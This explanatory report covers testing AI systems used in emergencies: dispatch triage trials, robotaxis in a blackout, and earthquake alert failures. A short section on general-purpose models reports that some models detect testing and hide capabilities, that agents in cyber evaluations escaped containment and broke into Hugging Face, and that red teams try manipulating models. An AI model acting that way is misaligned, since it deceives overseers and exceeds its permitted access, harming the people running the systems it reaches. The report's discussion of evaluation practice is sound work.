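# Pre-deployment testing and extreme-scenario validation for AI systems used in emergencies

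## AI systems in emergencies and how such systems are judged

Ambulance dispatchers, hospitals and weather services use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort emergency calls, rank patients by urgency and forecast dangerous storms. Other AI systems, such as driverless taxis, have no emergency role but operate where emergencies happen. Developers and buyers check both kinds of system before putting them into use, which is called pre-deployment testing. Most of these checks rely on conditions like those already on record. Extreme-scenario validation examines whether a system remains acceptable when conditions are rare, severe or new, and what happens to people when the system fails.

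Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure includes centres that were only evaluating it, so the share using AI on live emergency calls could be much smaller. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

### Systems built for emergencies, and everyday systems caught in one

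In Seattle, software from the Danish company Corti analyses every 911 medical call as it happens and shows the dispatcher a message when the call looks suitable for a nurse line instead of an ambulance. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring the message. The Fire Department had no figures to give the public on whether callers fared better or worse. By November, experts were calling on the department to suspend the tool until a public evaluation was complete, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026).

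New Orleans gives its call-triage tool a much narrower job. The tool starts only when all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*). A caller with anything else to report goes to a human, according to Northeastern University's *911 gets an AI assist*. Engineers call a stated range of conditions like this an operating domain.

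Patient triage is the same kind of sorting at the hospital door. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied a tool in three US emergency departments that takes a patient's age, vital signs and main complaint and suggests an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5; the nurse then assigns the level. After the tool arrived, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. That shortens waits if the lower levels are right and is dangerous if they are wrong. (Several of the paper's authors work for the tool's vendor, and its subject is money, not safety.)

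*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall on the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. The DeepMind model predicted the storm's strength less well than the US National Hurricane Center's blended forecast did. Human forecasters at the Center still decide what to tell the public, after combining several models, some built on AI and some on the equations of physics.

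Other AI systems are meant for everyday use but still end up operating in emergencies. Many of Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco stopped at intersections and blocked traffic during a power cut in December 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman called it a preview of an earthquake. Chatbots used for health advice are another example, since a person who asks ChatGPT for recipes may also ask it whether a sudden severe pain can wait until morning. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models of this kind, including ChatGPT's, on 50 written cases, some of which contained misleading cues.

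Whether a system was built for emergencies affects what its developer is likely to have tested. A company that sells call-triage software will at least have recordings of emergencies, while a robotaxi company may never have treated a citywide blackout as part of the job. That advantage may not extend to rare disasters. Dispatch centres routinely handle heart attacks, so their recordings include many of them, but those recordings may be no more likely to include an earthquake than a robotaxi's driving logs are.

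### Models, training data and tests

In this report, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. For call triage, the training data might be several years of recorded calls, each labelled with what turned out to be wrong with the patient. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels fairly well.

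A model can fit the quirks of its training examples and then do badly on new calls, so developers keep some examples out of training and use them only for checking. This held-out test set is often a random slice of the same records, but testing on cases that arrive later is tougher. Researchers at the Mount Sinai hospitals trained a model on 1.8 million past emergency visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then tested it on 46,912 new visits in September and October 2024, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). The model identified 70.8% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 64.8% for the triage nurses. This measure, the share of actual cases that are correctly identified, is called sensitivity.

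The Mount Sinai test used new patients, but they came to the same six emergency departments over two ordinary months. The test therefore did not measure how the model would perform if the patient population changed. Such a change is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

An AI model can become less accurate simply because its input data are produced differently, even when the conditions it is forecasting are no more unusual than before. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI weather model that starts each forecast from an "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere produced by the centre's conventional forecasting system. When the centre prepared an upgrade of the conventional system, the character of the analysis changed. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner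 and colleagues, reports that the existing AI model did noticeably worse when it started from the new analysis, with errors in near-surface temperature up to 20% larger.

The developers trained the model further on samples of the new analysis, and the loss disappeared, except for a small one in Arctic temperatures, which they suspect came from having too few winter examples. According to ECMWF, the retuned version went live with the upgrade on 12 May 2026. The shift did little harm because the engineers had several months of the new data before the switch and could test the old model on it, whereas a city seldom has sample data from an earthquake before it happens.

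### A dispatch centre with 1,000 calls a day

Suppose a city's dispatch centre takes 1,000 emergency calls a day. A model follows each call and flags those that appear life-threatening, and human dispatchers see the flags and decide what to send. The model could work like the one that *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes for Copenhagen, whose emergency service handles about 130,000 calls a year. Every second, the Copenhagen model uses the conversation so far to recalculate the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. Once the probability passes a fixed threshold, an alert can appear on the dispatcher's screen.

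Say that 50 of the day's 1,000 calls are truly life-threatening, and that the results look like this:

| | Model flags the call | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not life-threatening | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The model flags 45 of the 50 life-threatening calls, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also flags 95 calls that were not life-threatening. Two common ways of expressing these false alarms as a rate give very different impressions. They are 10% of all harmless calls (a specificity of 90%), but 68% of the model's 140 flags. The second rate is much higher because harmless calls outnumber life-threatening ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

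Lowering the threshold means the model misses fewer dying patients but gives more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. Where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

A missed call can be fatal. The clearest case is cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping and the patient needs chest compressions (CPR) at once, usually from the caller. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* gives the usual estimate that the chance of survival falls by 10% for every minute without CPR. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review of avoidable delays in treatment, reports that irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes. In the invented centre, a human dispatcher is still on the line when the model misses a call, and may well recognise the danger unaided. The five missed calls lead to harm only if the dispatchers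 miss them too, or have come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong.

If the system wrongly flags a call as urgent and the dispatcher acts on it, an ambulance goes out with its siren on to a patient who could have waited, and it is unavailable for the next caller who can't. Researchers call this over-triage, and the opposite error under-triage. *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints*, a South African study, cites over-triage rates from 23.4% to 78% in earlier research and warns that over-triage lengthens response times. Even a flag that the dispatcher rejects takes a moment's attention. That is probably tolerable at 95 flags a day, or about four an hour across the whole centre, but would not be if all 95 came within ten minutes.

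Without the model, the staff would do what most of them do now, which is to ask questions from a script and assign a priority from the answers. This has faults of its own. Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, compared the priorities that dispatchers in the Quebec City region gave to 96,099 cases with what paramedics found on arrival. The scripted system had a sensitivity of 94.5%: it gave an urgent priority to 18,405 of the 19,487 patients whom paramedics judged unstable or potentially so, and missed 1,082. It achieved this by sending help urgently to a great many people. About three in four of its urgent dispatches went to patients who turned out to be stable. (A patient who is stable when the ambulance arrives may still have sounded alarming on the telephone, so not all of those dispatches were mistakes in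 any useful sense.)

Other figures for human dispatchers are worse. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* covers 3,633 injured patients and reports a sensitivity of 85% but a specificity of only 11%, meaning that nearly nine in ten of the less severely injured also got a high priority. Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* that up to 25% of cardiac arrests go unrecognised in the first call.

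Any model should be judged against these numbers, because it has to improve on the staff and their script rather than be perfect. The numbers also show how hard a fair comparison is. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% across AI tools, and warns that the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition of under-triage. A vendor and a dispatch centre that both report "5% missed" may therefore be measuring different things.

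### Built to specification, or fit for use

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which is checking that it is fit for its real use. The specification for the invented centre might require the model to flag at least 90% of life-threatening calls and no more than 10% of the rest. The model narrowly passes on the figures in the table. Validating the model would mean checking whether people in danger get help sooner because of it.

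An AI system can recognise more emergencies than dispatchers do without helping them recognise more. In the Copenhagen trial, Blomberg and colleagues found that the model recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests against the dispatchers' 77.5%, though with more false alarms. Yet dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not. Seattle has had a milder version of this problem. The Fire Department introduced live prompts in December 2023 so that dispatchers would identify nurse-line calls more consistently. Beekman reported that calls to the nurse line rose by 32%, but dispatchers still used it at different rates. The department's medical director nevertheless told a symposium in 2025 that "we have now validated that this AI system can work", and proposed to turn it on for more serious calls. It may work in the sense that the prompts appear and dispatchers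 act on some of them, but that does not show that callers are better off.

Whether a system is fit for use also depends on which conditions count as use. A dispatch centre has to work during disasters, when the calls it receives are different. The specification above doesn't mention earthquakes, so verification won't check for them, and a validation study run during an ordinary autumn is very unlikely to include one. Even a large crash or a wildfire can leave operators answering hundreds of identical calls, according to Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*, a local newspaper report. An earthquake could add crushed limbs and gas leaks in numbers that the training data never contained, reported by callers on failing lines, while the dispatchers who are supposed to catch the model's mistakes have no time to spare.

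Last year the invented centre took 365,000 calls, none of them caused by an earthquake. The developers trained the model on most of those calls and tested it on the rest, where it had a sensitivity of 90%. The model passed, but the test included no earthquake calls, so it leaves open how the model will behave on the day of an earthquake.

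## What pre-deployment testing covers

Pre-deployment testing covers every check made before people rely on a system. A careful developer begins with old recordings, which cost little and put nobody at risk, and ends with a controlled trial on real calls. (A trial does affect real patients, but it still counts as testing, because the service has not yet committed itself to the tool and somebody is measuring the results.)

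### From old recordings to live calls

Testing starts with a held-out test set, which measures how accurate a model is on calls like those it learned from. When recordings are scarce, developers often use cross-validation. They divide the recordings into, say, three parts, train on two, test on the third, and rotate until every call has been tested once. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 2,980 calls to the dispatch centre in Bergen, Norway, and its model recognised 81.0% of the strokes.

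The researchers left out children and calls about pregnancy or psychiatric problems on an ethics committee's recommendation, so the results do not cover those callers. Strokes were also far more common in the test than in normal use. They made up 23% of the test calls, whereas Bergen has about 650 stroke patients and some 56,000 emergency calls a year, or roughly 1%. At the measured specificity of 79.6%, a live version would raise about 11,000 false alarms a year, and fewer than one in 20 flagged calls would involve a stroke. The researchers had not yet tuned the threshold, which would change these numbers.

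In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) built their models on Swedish records from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on later calls, from 2018. Calls from a different dispatch centre are a tougher test, but developers seldom use them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven of these developed a model, and none tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

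A model can perform well on average and still perform badly for one group. In the invented dispatch centre, suppose that 4% of life-threatening calls come from people speaking a second language, and that the model catches only 60% of those. Its overall sensitivity is still 90% if it catches 91.25% of the rest. Subgroup checks look for such gaps by splitting the results by language, age, sex or type of illness. They work only if group membership was recorded and the groups are large enough. Iversen and colleagues looked separately at 14 strokes that Bergen's staff had missed, and the model caught nine of them (64%). With so few cases, one more or one fewer caught would change that percentage by seven points.

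For robustness checks, testers take calls whose right answer they know and alter them, for example by adding traffic noise or cutting out words. If the model's answer changes although the patient's condition has not, they have found a weakness. Speech recognition is a likely source of weaknesses, since one system in Lee and colleagues' review made about 42 errors per 100 words. But testers can only apply alterations they have thought of, usually to recordings of ordinary emergencies. How a model handles a heart-attack call with added static is poor evidence of how it would handle a call about someone trapped under masonry.

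In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail. A red team for a dispatch tool might play callers who exaggerate to get an ambulance sooner, or send text messages containing instructions meant to manipulate a language model. This shows how easily a determined person can cause a failure. It reveals less about natural disasters, which can combine conditions that no attacker would bother to arrange.

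A team can run all of these checks on a laptop without a telephone line. Integration tests connect the model to the real telephone system and the dispatchers' screens, and load tests measure whether the equipment keeps up. The average number of calls in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the average call length. In the invented centre, 1,000 calls a day lasting four minutes each means about three calls at once. If the same 1,000 calls arrived within an hour, there would be about 67 at once. Testing only up to the busiest normal hour, with power, telephone lines and staffing as usual, does not show whether the system could handle that surge.

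In silent running, also known as shadow mode, the model processes live calls, but the staff handling them don't see its output. Developers can compare that output with the staff's decisions and the patients' eventual diagnoses. This shows whether the model's accuracy holds up on current calls, at no risk to callers. It can't show how dispatchers would react to the model's alerts, because they don't see them, and it covers only the emergencies that happen during the test period.

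A prospective trial shows staff the system's output and measures whether their decisions, or their patients' outcomes, improve. The most reliable trials randomly assign calls to be handled with or without the tool, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Trials cover a narrow range of conditions too, because researchers may exclude the most dangerous cases for ethical reasons.

### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest model

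The best-documented case is a 2019 study by Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, which used emergency calls from the Copenhagen region in 2014. Of the 108,607 usable calls, 918 concerned a cardiac arrest that the caller had not already begun to treat. Corti, the company whose software Seattle now uses, built the model, which turned the audio into text and then classified the text. The researchers used cross-validation so that they never scored the model on calls it had trained on.

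The model recognised 772 of the 918 cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers who took the calls recognised 665. Its median time to recognise an arrest was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It recognised 117 arrests that the dispatchers missed, while they recognised only 10 that it missed. However, it also raised about 2,900 false alarms over the year, or about eight a day.

The researchers discarded 724 recordings that were damaged or that cut off within ten seconds. This is a reasonable way to clean data, but in an earthquake a large share of calls might sound like the discarded ones. The researchers also pointed out that the model produced its result at the end of the call, too late to be of much use to a dispatcher, and that only a randomised trial could measure the effect on patients.

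In a trial from September 2018 to December 2019, Blomberg and colleagues tested the same model on live calls. Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, they randomly assigned the dispatcher to see an alert or not. They randomised 5,242 calls, most of which were false alarms. After excluding those and some others, such as repeat calls about the same patient, they analysed 654 confirmed arrests.

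Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when the alert could appear and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when the software suppressed it. This difference could easily be due to chance. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups, and they gave CPR instructions about equally often (64.8% and 61.9%).

The model's accuracy, on the other hand, was almost exactly what the recordings had predicted:

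| | Model, 2014 recordings | Model, live calls | Dispatchers, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 17.8% | 33.0% | 55.8% |

The held-out test measured the model's performance well, but it was a poor guide to whether the model would help anyone.

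Part of the explanation is that the trial included only arrests the model had flagged, and dispatchers could recognise most of these unaided. They already recognised 90.5% without alerts, so acting on every alert would have added only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10 points, so the trial could have missed a smaller benefit. The counts are compatible with alerts making recognition anything from about two points worse to seven points better.

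Dispatchers also did not always act on the alerts, more than four in five of which were false. The software gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers had little basis for deciding which alerts to believe. If they had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognised 22 more arrests. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that acting on every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more, but would have sent out 1,519 extra ambulances with lights and sirens (2.7% more than usual). They wrote that, in hindsight, they should have given the dispatchers more training.

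The trial's servers were also too small, so the model processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls that arrived. The gaps fell at random and did not bias the comparison, and the researchers ran the trial for longer. In routine service, however, one call in four would have had no AI support, at a volume of only about 460 calls a day and with no disaster under way.

Testing a model and testing the service around it are therefore separate jobs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly distinguish failures of components, such as a model or its servers, from failures of the working loop that connects them, which can occur even when each output seems plausible. More testing on the 2014 recordings would not have revealed the small servers or the ignored alerts. Later accounts can blur this distinction. Puticiu and colleagues write that the trial "further validated"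 live AI support, and quote the 93.1% and 90.5% without mentioning that the difference was not significant.

### Newer trials and deployments

Lee and colleagues found only one other randomised trial of dispatch AI up to August 2026, and it had a somewhat better result. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports this trial, which ran at two Swedish dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. It covered moments when one ambulance had become free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In a randomly chosen half of these cases, the screen marked the patient whom the model rated at highest risk.

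A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the sickest patient, judged by a standard score that crews calculate from pulse, breathing and other vital signs. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of shortages with the model's help and in 62.5% without it. Picking at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct. Dispatchers followed the model's suggestion in 81% of cases. The researchers estimate that dispatchers would have been correct in 72.2% of cases if they had always followed it.

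This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The researchers stopped at 1,245 shortages instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They filled in missing vital signs with a statistical method that uses random draws, and they say different draws could change the result from significant to non-significant. The two groups also had unequal numbers of shortages, possibly because dispatchers who did not get the model's help pressed the button again. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

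The Swedish trial came closer to emergency conditions than Copenhagen's did because it involved ambulance shortages, which disasters produce on a large scale. But the shortages were mild, with an average of 2.2 patients in each comparison. The trial excluded patients who needed lights and sirens, and dispatchers left out cases in which location or danger at the scene affected the choice, though those factors could decide most cases after an earthquake.

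Seattle followed a looser order of testing. According to Beekman, the Fire Department first used Corti's AI to check completed calls, which is close to silent running, and then switched on live prompts in December 2023. In late May 2026 the department confirmed that the tool had not had a public review. City officials are now considering whether to track how long patients wait for ambulances (Beekman, in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Without a record of waits from before the prompts began, it will be hard to tell what difference the prompts made.

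### General-purpose models and agents

A dispatch model performs one task, so its testers can define what counts as a pass. People will use a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, for almost anything, so its developer can't rely on a similar definition. Before release, the developer instead tests the model's broad abilities and looks for ways it could cause serious harm.

Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, including things that could be misused, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. A high score on a test of these abilities may be cause for concern. Underestimating them is the dangerous error, so testers have to work hard to get the model's best performance. Misuse evaluations examine how much the model would help someone with bad intentions. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers compare how well novices perform a task with and without the model.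 Red teams also try to persuade the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

Agents, which operate software instead of only producing text, need to be tested on whole task sequences. Beekman reports that the 911 agencies for Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, have begun using AI agents to answer their non-emergency lines. Testing such an agent properly requires playing out entire calls, because it could give a sensible reply at every turn and still transfer the caller too late. During the call, the agent must get the address right, notice when a noise complaint is really an assault, and transfer the caller while there is still time.

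Pan and colleagues list failures such as skipped checks, endless retries and late escalation to a human. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks the information to answer and passes the case to a person. They also recommend reporting how often a system succeeds on every one of several repeated attempts, a much stricter measure than the average success rate. If attempts are independent, an agent that completes a task 90% of the time will complete it eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

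The system may also change after testing. Pan and colleagues argue that the affected parts should be retested after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. A dispatch centre that builds on a company's general-purpose model would therefore need to know when the company updates it.

Government institutes, notably the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some general-purpose models before release. In late 2024, under earlier names, these two did this for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They have relied mainly on agreements with the companies for early access, and have concentrated on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Good results on these tests are weak evidence of how well a model will handle emergency triage, so anyone who wants to use it in a dispatch centre still has to run the tests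 described above.

Testing these models has become harder as they have improved. Some can detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in use or hide what they can do. Developers also increasingly use AI to run the evaluations, which makes the results harder for people to check. Testing can also cause harm. Pan and colleagues cite cyber evaluations in which agents escaped their containment and affected real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in one such evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

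Published tests of language models for dispatch work are still small or simulated. In one study that Lee and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics in 76.5% of written scenarios. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the figure is probably out of date. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a comparison on 12 real 911 calls, which the university presents as a proof of concept. Neither study used a language model on live emergency calls.

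### Faults that ordinary tests find cheaply

Ordinary testing finds many faults that a simulated disaster would be very unlikely to reveal:

- A higher average score can come with more dangerous mistakes. One model in Lee and colleagues' review was right more often than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%), but it gave too low a priority to 8.1% of patients, compared with their 6.7%.
- Misses can cluster. After Copenhagen put its model into routine use, an analysis of its errors found that missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who said the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers.
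- Distribution shift can creep in during use, for instance when staff start writing their notes differently. The committee monitoring the Swedish trial suspected a decline early on, and the researchers retrained the model in December 2021.
- The answer can leak into the data. A model that reads dispatchers' notes may learn to repeat what the dispatcher has already concluded. It will score well on old records and add nothing during a call. Developers can catch this by giving the model only the information that was available at the moment of decision.
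- Some faults are plain software errors, such as an age in months that the program reads as years, or an alert that opens behind another window.

A disaster exercise is a poor way to look for most of these. If testers simulate 300 urgent calls from an earthquake, a system that under-triages 8.1% of them would make about 24 such mistakes, and one that under-triages 6.7% would make about 20. Testers could not tell the two systems apart from a single exercise, but they could easily do so with a year of ordinary recordings.

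Small improvements on ordinary days also add up. If ordinary testing led to a fix that cut the invented centre's missed life-threatening calls from five a day to four, the model would catch 365 more of them a year.

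## Rare, extreme and unexpected events

A year of ordinary recordings is good evidence about ordinary calls, but how much testers can learn from it about a disaster depends on what is unusual about that disaster. "Rare", "extreme" and "unexpected" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An event is rare if it seldom happens, extreme if it is severe, and unexpected if it was not among the cases that the designers and testers worked from. Rarity leaves testers with few examples. Severity makes mistakes more harmful and may take a system's inputs outside the range of its training data. If an event is unexpected, testers don't know to test for it.

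Cardiac arrest is about as severe as a medical emergency can be, but it is routine for a dispatch centre. Copenhagen's had two or three cases a day in 2014, which was enough to train and test a model. The end of summer time is rare, coming once a year, but everybody knows the date in advance and it normally does little harm. When the clocks go back, one hour of the night happens twice, so a program that sorts waiting calls by local time could put a new call ahead of an older one.

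Unexpected events can be common and mild. For example, a software update might make phones mistake a skier's fall for a car crash and dial the emergency number. A dispatch centre near a ski resort might then get several automatic calls a day that nobody had planned for.

| Event | Rare? | Extreme? | Unexpected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac-arrest call | No | Yes, for the patient | No |
| Clocks going back | Yes | No | No |
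| Automatic calls from falling skiers | No | No | Yes, at first |
| One dark traffic light | No | No | No |
| Hundreds of dark traffic lights at once | Yes | Yes | Perhaps to a robotaxi company, but not to an electricity company |

How rare an event is depends on how broadly one defines it. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Android-based alert system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. Earthquakes are therefore routine for that system, but very large ones are not. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) counts 11,231 detections between April 2021 and April 2025, the strongest of which had a magnitude of 7.8. Pooling records from around the world provides more examples of rare events, but this helps only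 to the extent that one place resembles another.

"Extreme" can also mean either severe consequences or severe conditions. A cardiac arrest has severe consequences, but the call arrives on a normal line and resembles hundreds in the training data. A call from someone trapped under rubble may be just as serious for the caller and much less like the calls the model was trained on.

### When failures arrive together

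Suppose a city has 1,000 sets of traffic lights and each is dark on one day in 1,000, so that on average one is dark on any given day. If these failures were independent, ten or more sets would be dark on the same day about once in 25,000 years. But a power cut can darken hundreds at once, so ten or more are dark on the same day about as often as large power cuts happen.

The fourth property is correlation, meaning that one event causes many changes at once. A system that handles each change well on its own can still fail when they happen together. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during San Francisco's power cut, but that a spike in their requests for human confirmation created a backlog.

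After an earthquake, the model in the invented dispatch centre would have to handle noise and unfamiliar injuries together, and it may fail to do so even if it can handle each alone. The earthquake would also raise demand while cutting power, communications and staffing, since some dispatchers would be hurt or looking for their families. If calls rose tenfold and half the staff could not come in, each remaining dispatcher would have 20 times the usual load.

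Correlation also makes average error rates misleading. The invented centre's model misses five life-threatening calls a day, or 1,825 a year. A model that missed four on every ordinary day and 369 on the day of an earthquake would have the same yearly total. But dispatchers have a fair chance of catching four or five mistakes spread over a day, and almost no chance of catching 369 during a disaster.

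Correlated demand can overload an emergency system, as happened with the Earthquake Network (EQN), a phone app that detects earthquakes and warns its users. On 6 February 2023, EQN detected a magnitude-7.8 earthquake in southern Türkiye and sent out warnings. Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024), in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, report that as people rushed to install the app, the number of Turkish users rose from 33,000 to 225,000 within a few hours, which overloaded the servers. When a magnitude-7.5 earthquake struck nine hours after the first, EQN failed to detect it, although the detection method was sound and the servers had enough capacity for a normal day.

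### The operating domain and the four scenario areas

Testers need a stated operating domain to know which conditions to cover. For the invented centre, the domain might be calls in English or Spanish, on a clear line, at no more than 100 an hour, with at least six dispatchers on duty. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses the term "edge cases" for rare situations on the boundaries of an operating domain. An earthquake could take the centre well outside its domain, breaking all four conditions within minutes.

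A developer could exclude major disasters from the system's domain, which may be the honest choice. But one can still happen while the system is running, and someone or something has to notice that the system is now outside its domain. New Orleans limited its call-triage tool to conditions that a computer can check, such as all operators being busy. A major disaster is much harder to check for, because staff may not recognise one until they have taken dozens of calls. A robotaxi also can't leave the street just because it has become unsuitable for driving.

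Vehicle engineers have a standard for hazards of this sort, ISO 21448, published by ISO (2022), the international standards body. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken. A draft of the standard from ISO (2021) gives the example of a system that can't handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. Broken parts fall under a different standard, ISO 26262. (A disaster doesn't respect this division. An earthquake could break one camera and leave the others working perfectly in a street that looks like nothing in the training data.)

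ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Applied to the dispatch centre, this gives four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a clear call about chest pain, which the model handles well | Area 2: calls in a second language, where developers know that the model misses more emergencies |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd kind of call that nobody has considered but the model would handle well | Area 3: an odd kind of call that nobody has considered and the model would mark as harmless |

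Hodge and colleagues explain that verification concentrates on Area 2, the known hazards, and validation on Area 3, the unknown ones. This fits the distinction between meeting a specification and being fit for use, because a specification can list only the hazards that somebody has thought of. Developers aim to shrink both areas by fixing known problems and by finding and fixing unknown ones.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the standard as requiring that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meet criteria set in advance, and that the manufacturer keep monitoring its vehicles on the road. Engineers can measure this risk indirectly by driving or simulating many varied situations and recording how often a new hazard turns up. If new hazards keep appearing, more probably remain. This method works for fairly common hazards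 but reveals very little about an earthquake that comes once in 200 years, because the test fleet is unlikely to be on the road when it happens.

### Gray swans and black swans

*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines gray swans as extreme events that are plausible but that nobody has observed. Hurricane Fiona, for instance, travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal found that small changes to the weather it developed from could have made it turn west and hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure even lower than Sandy's. Forecasters and city planners can prepare for such a storm even though none has occurred.

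A black swan is an event that nobody foresaw, but whether an event qualifies depends on whose knowledge is considered. A citywide blackout might surprise a robotaxi company even though the local electricity company has a plan for it. Asking seismologists, engineers and experienced dispatchers what they worry about is therefore an easy way to turn some black swans into gray swans, which are rare but foreseen.

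Testers can validate a system against known hazards directly and against gray swans by constructing scenarios. They can't write a test for a specific black swan, because nobody has imagined it. They can still prepare for its effects, because a dispatch centre can be disrupted in far fewer ways than there are possible causes. If the centre can handle ten times the usual calls on backup power with half its staff, that will help in an earthquake, a cyberattack or a disaster that nobody has imagined. This preparation has limits, because a truly new event might also have effects that nobody has imagined.

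### Android's earthquake alerts in February 2023

The Turkish earthquakes of 6 February 2023 also tested Google's much larger system, Android Earthquake Alerts. Every Android phone contains an accelerometer, the sensor that detects when the user turns the screen sideways. While a phone is charging and lying still, its software uses this sensor to look for sudden shaking.

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which do little damage, followed by slower and more destructive S-waves. Phones that detect the P-waves send a signal and a rough location to Google's servers. The servers check whether the pattern across many phones fits an earthquake, since thunder can also shake many phones at once (Simon, 2026, *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*). The servers then estimate the earthquake's magnitude, calculate how far strong shaking will spread, and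 send alerts, which travel far faster than the seismic waves.

The magnitude estimate largely determines who gets which alert. In 2023 the system had two alert levels, "Be Aware" for areas where it predicted weak shaking and "Take Action" for areas where it predicted moderate or stronger shaking. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification that does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting, while "Take Action" fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm whatever the phone's settings.

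The first earthquake began at 04:17, when most people were asleep. According to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, the system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 after 7.1 seconds, and the estimate never rose above 4.9. The true magnitude was 7.8. Each whole step on this scale represents about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as the system's highest estimate implied.

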